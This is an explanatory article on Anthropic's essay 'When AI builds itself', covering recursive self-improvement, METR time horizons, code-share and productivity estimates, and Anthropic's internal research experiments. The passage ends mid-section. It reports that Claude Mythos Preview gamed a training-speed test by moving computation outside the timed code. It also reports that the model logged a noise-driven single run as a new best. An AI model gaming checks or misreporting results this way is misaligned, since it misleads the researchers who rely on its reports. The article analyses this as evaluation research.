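# Anthropic's essay "When AI builds itself": its evidence, its warning and the responses

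## What the essay is and the ideas it depends on

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is an essay on the use of AI to build more capable AI. Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. These programs learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write prose or code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. The essay appeared on 4 June 2026. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside the company, and drew on public tests and previously unreleased internal figures from Anthropic.

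Anthropic had launched the Institute three months earlier, on 11 March 2026, as Wisdom Ekpotu reported in *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* (2026). It combined three existing teams: the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find their limits; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI; and Economic Research, which tracks AI's effects on jobs. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the staff at around 30. Clark, who leads the Institute, was a technology journalist and then OpenAI's policy director before co-founding Anthropic, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a profile by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

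The Institute's staff can see information that only the builders of the most advanced systems have, and Anthropic promised that they would report on it candidly. Because of that access, the essay contains figures that outsiders could not have compiled, and outsiders cannot check most of them.

In "When AI builds itself", Favaro and Clark argue that Claude already does a growing share of the work of building Claude, and that this speeds the work up. If the trend goes far enough and enough computing power is available, they argue, it will lead to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. They call this recursive self-improvement. They say it has not happened and is not inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

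These steps need different kinds of support. The claim that AI speeds up Anthropic's work is about one company in the recent past, so data can support or contradict it. The claim that the trend leads to AI building its successor is an extrapolation beyond anything yet observed. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that many observers accepted the first claim but doubted the second. The claim about institutions depends on how soon AI could build its successor, because a government can prepare more in twenty years than in two.

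Some press coverage dropped the essay's hedges. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* opened by stating that AI "soon" will advance itself without human involvement, which is stronger than anything Favaro and Clark wrote. Clark told Axios that the main news was signs that AI progress would speed up in the coming years, contrary to what some people think. OpenAI had already published its own concerns about recursive self-improvement in December 2025, but the phrase spread widely on social media only after Anthropic's essay.

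### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* lists data, algorithms, skilled people and compute as the inputs to one. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models.

Engineers assemble the data and write the software that splits one huge calculation across many thousands of chips. Researchers try out ideas on small models, because a full-sized training run costs too much to use as a test. A change that helps at small scale may go into the next large run. That run begins with pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text and the training program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. According to the UK paper, the model learns most of its core capabilities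 at this stage. Later stages make the model useful. People or other models rate its answers, or it attempts tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems, and the training program reinforces what worked. Staff then test what the model can do and whether it is safe to release, and use the results to plan the next round of experiments.

Favaro and Clark divide this work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It reports on an expert workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.

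AI is used at every stage of the process, but most deeply in engineering, where models write and debug code and look for ways to make it run faster. Models also filter training data and help with safety training. They grade other models' answers too, on a scale that Toner and colleagues describe as massive. One workshop participant from an AI company had used internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built unaided. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at running experiments that somebody else has specified.

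The remaining work is mostly deciding which problem matters, how to share out scarce compute and whether to believe a surprising result. AI researchers call this judgement research taste. Favaro and Clark illustrate it with the stages of a career. A manager tells a new employee to fix a broken export button, and asks a more experienced one to find out why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Favaro and Clark say Claude can now take on the slow network but is still much worse than people at deciding what to build. They see this weakness as the gap between today's AI and a system that can build itself.

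The essay is about AI building models, which is only part of what an AI company does. Toner and colleagues point out that someone also has to raise money, hire people, and buy and manage the hardware. A system that could do all of an AI company's research would still need chips and electricity, which is why the thesis includes the condition "enough compute".

### Definitions

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, and that each successor can do the same. If a model built a better model that could not build a better one itself, the improvement would not be recursive.

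AI research and development (R&D) automation is a broader term, meaning that AI does a growing share of the work of building AI, while people may still set the goals and judge the results. Toner and colleagues instead define it as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. Their wording makes acceleration true by definition, which is awkward here because whether automation has accelerated progress at Anthropic is disputed.

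A benchmark is a test with fixed tasks and scoring, so that different models' results can be compared. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model the code of a real open-source project and a real bug report, then runs the project's own tests on the model's fix. A benchmark saturates when models score so close to full marks that it can no longer show which of them is better.

Time horizon is a measure from METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do. METR's researchers work out how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours therefore fails about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may spend ten minutes on each.

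Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) makes alignment more important, because a system that builds its successor also shapes how the successor behaves, so a fault that is rare in one generation could become common a few generations later.

### Writing code, speeding up progress, building a successor

The phrase "AI builds AI" can mean that AI writes the code at an AI company, that AI makes AI capabilities improve faster, or that AI builds its successor unaided. People easily confuse these meanings, but none of them implies the next.

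Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the code it merges into its codebase to Claude. That figure alone doesn't show how much faster AI research is going. Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes up half the time of a research project and AI makes coding eight times faster. The other half, spent waiting for training runs and interpreting the results, takes as long as before. The whole project then takes about 56% as long, making it roughly 1.8 times as fast. The gain is smaller still if much of the additional code doesn't improve the models. Evidence of acceleration has to show that the models' capabilities are improving faster than in an earlier period, and by more than extra spending on compute would explain.

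AI development can keep accelerating for years while people make every important decision. A laboratory whose staff choose the experiments and judge the results has very good tools, but it is not a self-improving system, however fast it moves. An AI system might also build a successor alone, yet do it more slowly or at greater expense than a mixed team of people and AI.

Companies' own descriptions can blur the difference. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, as "instrumental in creating itself", although OpenAI staff directed the work. The AI newsletter Turing Post suggests asking what the system improves. Most "self-improving" agents today improve their own prompts, tools, memory and code. Full RSI would improve the process that produces models, including the data, architecture, training methods and evaluation of a stronger successor.

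Experts disagree about what the current use of AI in AI research amounts to. Some see it as the start of a feedback loop, and others compare it to the arrival of spreadsheets or modern programming languages. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works and each can fit the same data to its own view.

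### From the "intelligence explosion" to the essay

The idea is about sixty years old. I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had worked as a statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. (Some writers date the paper to 1964. Good's own note, which *Good 1964* reproduces, explains why: the final version dates from May of that year.)

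Good's argument starts with a machine that already outperforms people at everything, and he does not address whether each improvement might be harder to find than the last. He also thought that building the machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought. Today's developers instead got capable models by training them, without first working out how thinking works.

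Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, took up the idea around 2000 and gave it a more definite mechanism. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described a single "seed" AI that is designed to improve itself and becomes superintelligent. He thought an extremely fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, defines a seed AI as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It might start with very little intelligence and pass the human level after many rounds. In a December 2008 post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued that a process which can develop other processes should either stall or explode once it is turned on itself, and he thought steady progress at a human pace was the least likely outcome.

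Favaro and Clark use the term differently, for an AI system that takes over the work of an AI company's staff and produces a new model. A large language model's abilities lie in its parameters, which no programmer wrote line by line. To get a better model, developers change the data, the design or the training method, then train a new model and test it. A self-improving system would do the same, and each generation would require chips, electricity and time. A program that edits its own source code faces much less of that delay, which is part of why the older picture suggested such an abrupt takeoff. A seed AI could also begin with almost no ability, while the essay begins with models that already do much of the work of professional engineers.

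The older argument does not depend on source code, though. Good and Yudkowsky both relied on feedback, in which the product of a process improves the process itself, and the essay relies on it too. The essay also shares their worry about control. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky was already asking in 2001 how an AI's goals could survive repeated rounds of self-modification.

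### The Claude models

Favaro and Clark measure progress by comparing successive versions of Claude. Since 2024 Anthropic has sold most versions in three sizes, called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus from smallest to largest. Mythos, introduced in 2026, is a more capable line than Opus.

| Year | Models in the essay, in order of release |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Claude 1, Claude 2 |
| 2024 | Claude Opus 3, Claude 3 Haiku |
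| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 |

Claude Code, which also comes up throughout the essay, is a tool that lets Claude models edit and run code on a computer. Anthropic first released it as a research preview in February 2025.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. Two of the essay's charts list it twice, once from when Anthropic's staff could first use it and once from its announcement. Toner and colleagues found that AI companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, so a company's internal figures can reflect models that nobody outside has yet tried.

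The list was slightly out of date when the essay appeared, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.8 a week earlier, on 28 May. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to general customers, while access to Mythos is restricted. Claude Opus 5 came next, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. Anthropic released version 5.1 of both Fable and Mythos on 1 September and version 5.2 of both on 9 November. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* presents the newest Fable as the company's most capable model for technical work. By December 2026, Anthropic had released three Mythos models newer than Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the essay's data.

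## The benchmarks and coding figures in the essay

Favaro and Clark begin with three public benchmarks, which measure what a model can do on a test. They then turn to Anthropic's own records of how much code its staff merge and how much of it Claude writes. Anthropic offers these internal figures as evidence of how models' abilities affect the work of building AI, which no public test can measure.

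### Time horizons

Most of the public evidence is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Favaro and Clark report that Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes on software tasks in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. Favaro and Clark put the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven months in the earlier trend.

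A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold. The rise from an hour and a half to 12 hours is eightfold, and the step before it is more than 22-fold, so these three models alone imply a doubling time nearer three months. If the four-month trend continues from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the horizon would reach 96 hours, or twelve eight-hour working days, in early 2027. Favaro and Clark accordingly thought that tasks taking a person days could come into range in 2026, and tasks taking weeks in 2027.

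METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, precisely specified and scored by a program. The professionals are new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour horizon to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the code. Models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

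The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take it literally, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and it had often estimated how long they take humans instead of measuring it. In March, METR (2026) described a statistical mistake it had just fixed. The correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that its tasks gave unreliable results above that length.

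The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR happened to give its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

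It is harder to say whether the trend really sped up. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and got a steeper trend, partly because its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Those models had not changed, so that part of the steepening came from the new measurements. But there is some independent support for a real change. The post *METR Time Horizons* points to a composite of many benchmarks by the research organisation Epoch AI, on which progress also became about twice as fast in early 2024.

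Equal multiples in time horizon may also not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. About two thirds of the doublings between Opus 3 and Sonnet 3.7 fall within the easier range, below 30 minutes. The eightfold step from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6 lies entirely above it, so that step is probably more impressive.

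A horizon at 50% reliability is also not much use to somebody who wants to hand over a day's work. Favaro and Clark say the trend looks the same at 80% reliability, and METR agrees. Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* disagreed, pointing out that Opus 4.6's result at 80% fits a slower, straight-line trend through earlier models. One suspected that noise had inflated its result at 50%.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026, adding harder tasks, some of them far longer and more open-ended than the old ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. So the essay's forecast for 2026 came true.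 The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* described as likely in 2026 or 2027 has not appeared yet.

The same update found a weakness that the headline number doesn't reflect. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are easiest to train on problems whose answers a program can check, so a benchmark made of such problems probably overstates how well models do other work.

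The writer Ramez Naam thinks the overstatement is enormous. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google had released on their internal AI use. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times Google's. He reconstructed the benchmark figures from Epoch AI's composite score rather than using METR's own measurements, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But a trial at Epoch AI also suggests that benchmarks overstate how well models do real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave those two models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

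### SWE-bench and CORE-Bench

On SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports, models' scores rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years. Favaro and Clark add in a footnote that benchmarks often saturate below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or impossible and some answer keys are wrong.

A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes by recent AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of SWE-bench. OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). The rise in scores from near zero still reflects a large gain in ability, but the benchmark can't measure any further gain.

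CORE-Bench is closer to research. The model gets a published paper's code and data and has to rerun the analysis to see whether it reproduces the reported results. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Favaro and Clark fairly call this ability a prerequisite for original research, since someone else has already chosen the question and designed the experiment. The model has to get unfamiliar software running and read off the right numbers, which is tedious work that research assistants do. A saturated score means that models can now do most of the benchmark's tasks.

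### How much code, and compared with when

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have publicly cited a higher figure, 90% or more, but it includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only lines that staff merged to production and Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines are in files that other software generated.

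A high share of AI-written code implies a smaller gain in productivity than it seems to. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Redwood, a non-profit that works on AI safety, guessed that even if AI did write 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A reader of Redwood's blog objected that developers are responsible for the code they merge, so the gain could be that small only if the quality of merged code had dropped a great deal. The objection has some force when applied to the essay's figure, because that figure leaves out throwaway scripts.

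The share also doesn't measure whether people produce more in total, so Favaro and Clark add a count of lines per engineer. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 8 times its earlier level. The introduction gives that earlier period as "2021-2025", but the body gives it as 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and then rose during 2025, reaching 2.5 times the old level by the last quarter, according to figures that the METR researcher Thomas Kwa cites. Even if it had been 2.5 times the old level throughout 2025, the average for 2021–2025 would be only 1.3 times that level, and the multiple for 2026 would be about 6. The 8-fold figure therefore fits the 2024 baseline, and the introduction seems to be a slip.

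The figure is also an average, which Kwa (2026) points out is total code divided by active contributors, meaning everyone who has merged code in the past twelve months. A few people who run many agents at once could pull it far above the median, so it may not describe "the typical engineer", as Favaro and Clark put it.

Favaro and Clark say that the figure of 8 is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure the quantity of code and not its quality. They add that Anthropic doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write. Their footnote on GitHub, the platform that hosts much of the world's software, suggests that the surge extends beyond Anthropic. Developers on GitHub made about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, and by mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. This 14-fold rise presumably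 overstates the growth in useful software.

### Asking people how much faster they are

In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, so it excluded work that was worth doing only because of AI. Favaro and Clark expect the true figure to be somewhat lower, explaining in a footnote that METR has shown people are bad at making this estimate.

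METR's evidence comes from a randomised trial in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed real tasks on their own projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. They believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). If Anthropic's staff misjudged their speed by the same proportion, they would perceive a speedup of a little under 3 times as 4 times. This is only an illustration, because the developers in the trial used much weaker models and some of their error came from inexperience with AI, which is not much of a problem at Anthropic.

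Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but METR (2026) reported in February that the design no longer worked. The new trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among ten developers from the original study (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the 47 newcomers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

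But METR thinks both understate the gain, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI had dropped out. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do by hand, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. People who ran several agents at once could no longer say how long any one task had taken.

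The best experimental evidence of a slowdown is out of date, and the experiment meant to replace it gives only weak evidence of a speed-up. METR's finding that people misjudge their own speed is still a good reason to discount the 4-fold figure, but it doesn't show by how much.

### What eight times as much code is worth

In *Because 8 ≈ e²*, a note of July 2026, Kwa tries to get from code to research without asking anybody how productive they feel. His question is how much more a researcher achieves overall, given that the researcher produces 8 times as much code. He starts with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

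$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $q_n$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ is the amount of other work a researcher does, and $\beta$ is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. If AI multiplies code by $M$ and helps with nothing else, it multiplies output by $U = M^{\beta}$. If $M = 8$ and researchers spent half their time coding before AI, $U = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$.

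This is well above the 1.8 in the previous section's simple example, where coding also took up half the time and became eight times faster. Each project there needed a fixed amount of code, so a person who finished projects 1.8 times as fast would write only 1.8 times as much code. Even infinitely fast coding could at most double the total amount of code. Anthropic's 8-fold figure therefore means that its staff now write much more code per project. Kwa assumes they do so because the extra code is worth their time, and the argument depends heavily on this.

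Cobb-Douglas builds in one particular answer to how well code can stand in for other work, so Kwa also tries a more general formula:

$$Y = \left[\beta\, q_n^{\rho} + (1-\beta)\, q_o^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

The number $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, is low if code and other work are like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without the other. It is high if they are like butter and margarine. Let $g$ be the factor by which AI raises the code a person produces per hour. If researchers divide their time in the best way both before and after AI, then

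$$U^{\sigma-1} = \beta\, g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)$$

Total code rises by $g$ times the change in hours spent coding, and substituting the best division of time gives

$$M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

Outsiders don't know $g$, but they do know that $M = 8$. For any chosen $\sigma$, the two equations then fix both $g$ and $U$:

| $\sigma$ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift $U$ |
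|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column barely changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people spend less time on it, so 8 times the output requires a very large speed-up per hour, which frees many hours for everything else. If code is a good substitute, people spend nearly all their time on it, and a modest speed-up per hour is enough.

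The title refers to a coincidence. Close to $\sigma = 1$, the change in $\ln U$ is approximately

$$\beta(1-\beta)\left[-\ln M + \frac{(\ln M)^2}{2}\right](\sigma - 1)$$

The bracket is zero when $\ln M = 2$, or $M = e^2 \approx 7.39$. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that, so the answer hardly depends on $\sigma$.

The result depends on $\beta$, which Kwa sets at one half. That is roughly the median answer from people he asked, and he says he is quite unsure of it. Under Cobb-Douglas, a researcher who used to spend a third of their time coding would gain exactly a factor of 2, since the cube root of 8 is 2.

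Kwa looks more closely at whether a line of code today is worth as much as a line in 2024. If AI speeds up unimportant code far more than important code, his estimate of the uplift drops to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In METR's early trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase in code to about 4.4 times, and the uplift falls to around 2. People may also write code they hardly need. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for watching agents run and redoing a project's entire statistics for one sanity check.

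He still thinks the uplift is probably above 2, and suggests 2.5. One of his better arguments uses the quarterly figures, which rose from 2.5 times the old level to 5.8 and then 8 in half a year. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models' code was not much wordier, so wordier code can't explain most of the rise.

His colleague Nate Rush disagrees. Rush estimates that the real increase is about 2.5 times if AI is 1.5 times as verbose and about half the code has very little value. Kwa's formula would convert that to an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also thinks no single metric can settle the question this early. That seems right, since nobody outside Anthropic can measure either adjustment, and ordinary values for them are enough to move the result across the threshold in Kwa's argument.

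An uplift for researchers also doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because progress depends on compute as well as labour. Kwa quotes one estimate that an uplift of 2.83 would speed up research and development by only 1.77 times. METR later looked at progress directly. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate and that the cause of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

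Better measures of code are possible. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change merged into the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged changes estimated to require more than 24 hours of unaided work. Measuring hours avoids counting wordy code as extra output, but a needless feature still counts in full.

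### Whether the code works

Anthropic first assesses quality using Claude Code sessions, which it sorts by difficulty. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what an answer would look like, Anthropic puts Claude's success rate at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. One such session dealt with a routine upgrade that had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix, in about two hours instead of two or three days.

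Another Claude judges each session, counting it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The judge may miss the same mistakes as the agent because both are Claude models, and a user who misses a mistake won't complain about it. Favaro and Clark add that changes in what staff ask for can move the rate in the short term. The rise from about 26% to 76% still appears real despite these problems, and it fits with their report that staff have had to correct or take over from Claude less and less often for a year. But the rate measures whether sessions were satisfactory at the time, and a code change that looks fine today can cause trouble in three months.

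Anthropic offers only opinion on whether other engineers can understand and build on Claude's code. Many of its staff think the code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about equal now, but they don't all agree.

In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses Claude, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, though that is one person's guess. Favaro and Clark say the work would not otherwise have been done, so Anthropic didn't save four years of labor. It did get a far more reliable service, which is evidence against the idea that code nobody would have written by hand must be nearly worthless.

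Claude now reviews code as well as writing it. An automated reviewer reads every proposed change before it merges, which matters more as human review becomes a bottleneck. Anthropic ran this reviewer over its past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat site. That is useful, because skilled engineers had written and shipped those bugs. But because the test used known failures, it can't measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms or how well it catches the kinds of mistake that Claude itself makes.

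## The research experiments in the essay

Most of the coding figures cover tasks that an engineer had already chosen for Claude. Favaro and Clark also describe three experiments that test how much of the research process Claude can do. In the first, Claude speeds up code that trains a small model. In the second, it works for days on an open problem in AI safety, and in the third, it picks the next step in someone else's investigation.

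### Making training code faster

Anthropic repeats one test whenever it releases a model. Claude gets working code that trains a small AI model, and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. The score is the original training time divided by the fastest time Claude achieves, averaged over many attempts. Cutting the training time from 60 minutes to 3 would score 20.

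Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4. Favaro and Clark conclude that in this part of research Claude has gone from "super helpful to superhuman in under a year".

They also warn in a footnote against reading 52 as a real training speed-up, because the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If a piece of code takes 100 seconds and a perfect version would take 2, the highest possible score is 50. If a good engineer has already cut the time to 2.5 seconds, the perfect version is only 1.25 times as fast. AI companies pay specialists to optimise the code that trains their frontier models, so that code is presumably much closer to the 2.5-second version.

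A score of 52 doesn't mean 13 times as much work as a score of 4. In a related Anthropic test, Claude speeds up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Anthropic equates a 4-fold speed-up of the kernel with one hour of human work, a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours. Going from 200-fold to 300-fold therefore takes a person 32 hours, far longer than the seven hours needed to go from 4-fold to 200-fold. The training-code test has a human benchmark only for a score of 4, so it can't show how long a person would need to reach 52.

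The scores themselves needed correcting. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. The one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes a bug that affected every earlier run of this test. Training time depends partly on the processor, and runs had used whichever type of processor happened to be free. Anthropic fixed the processor type and ran the test again, with about 30 attempts per model:

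| Model | Published score | Re-run, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99 | 3.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.50 | 6.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53 | 16.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09 | 30.75 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42 | 60.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77 | 50.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | none | 69.61 |

(In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic had given that model's score as 51.91, which is where the essay's 52 comes from. The June table lists 42.42 as the published score instead.)

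The new runs support the essay's overall finding. Scores rose about 15-fold from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, compared with 17-fold in the essay. The human mark of 4 dates from before the fix, but even a 50% error in it would matter little next to a score of 60. Opus 4 looks better in the new runs, which put it close to the human mark by May 2025. Progress was also uneven. Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 because it usually stopped after one more round of optimisation and accepted the result as good enough. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so the score depends on persistence as well as skill. Mythos 5 then beat Mythos Preview by only 14%, perhaps because the starting code has little waste left to remove.

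Claude Mythos Preview also cheated in some attempts at this test. It moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, so the timed part only had to look up a finished answer. Anthropic had not seen a model do this on this test before. It excluded attempts that failed validation, and staff checked the top-scoring ones by hand.

Something similar happened in ordinary work, when a user asked Mythos Preview to optimise some code. The model ran about 160 further experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a single run of 7.473 as a new best. A researcher who believed that record would have credited the code with a 1.4% gain that came from noise. Anthropic lists this as an example of how the model falls short of the company's own researchers.

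By September 2026 the test had stopped being useful for judging risk. Anthropic didn't run it on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the highest human scores on many of its automated research tests. METR tested that model on a similar task, a version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR added that Anthropic may have trained its models on tasks of this kind.

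### An automated researcher on weak-to-strong supervision

If an AI system is better than people at some kind of work, people can't reliably tell its good answers from its bad ones, which makes it hard to train. Researchers study a small version of this problem using a weak AI model in place of people and a strong one in place of the system they have to supervise. The weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers train the strong model on those labels. They want a method that brings out as much of the strong model's ability as correct labels would.

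Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The weak and strong models were small open models from the Qwen family, with about half a billion and 4 billion parameters. In the main task, a model has to pick the better of two chat replies. Wen and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

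$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

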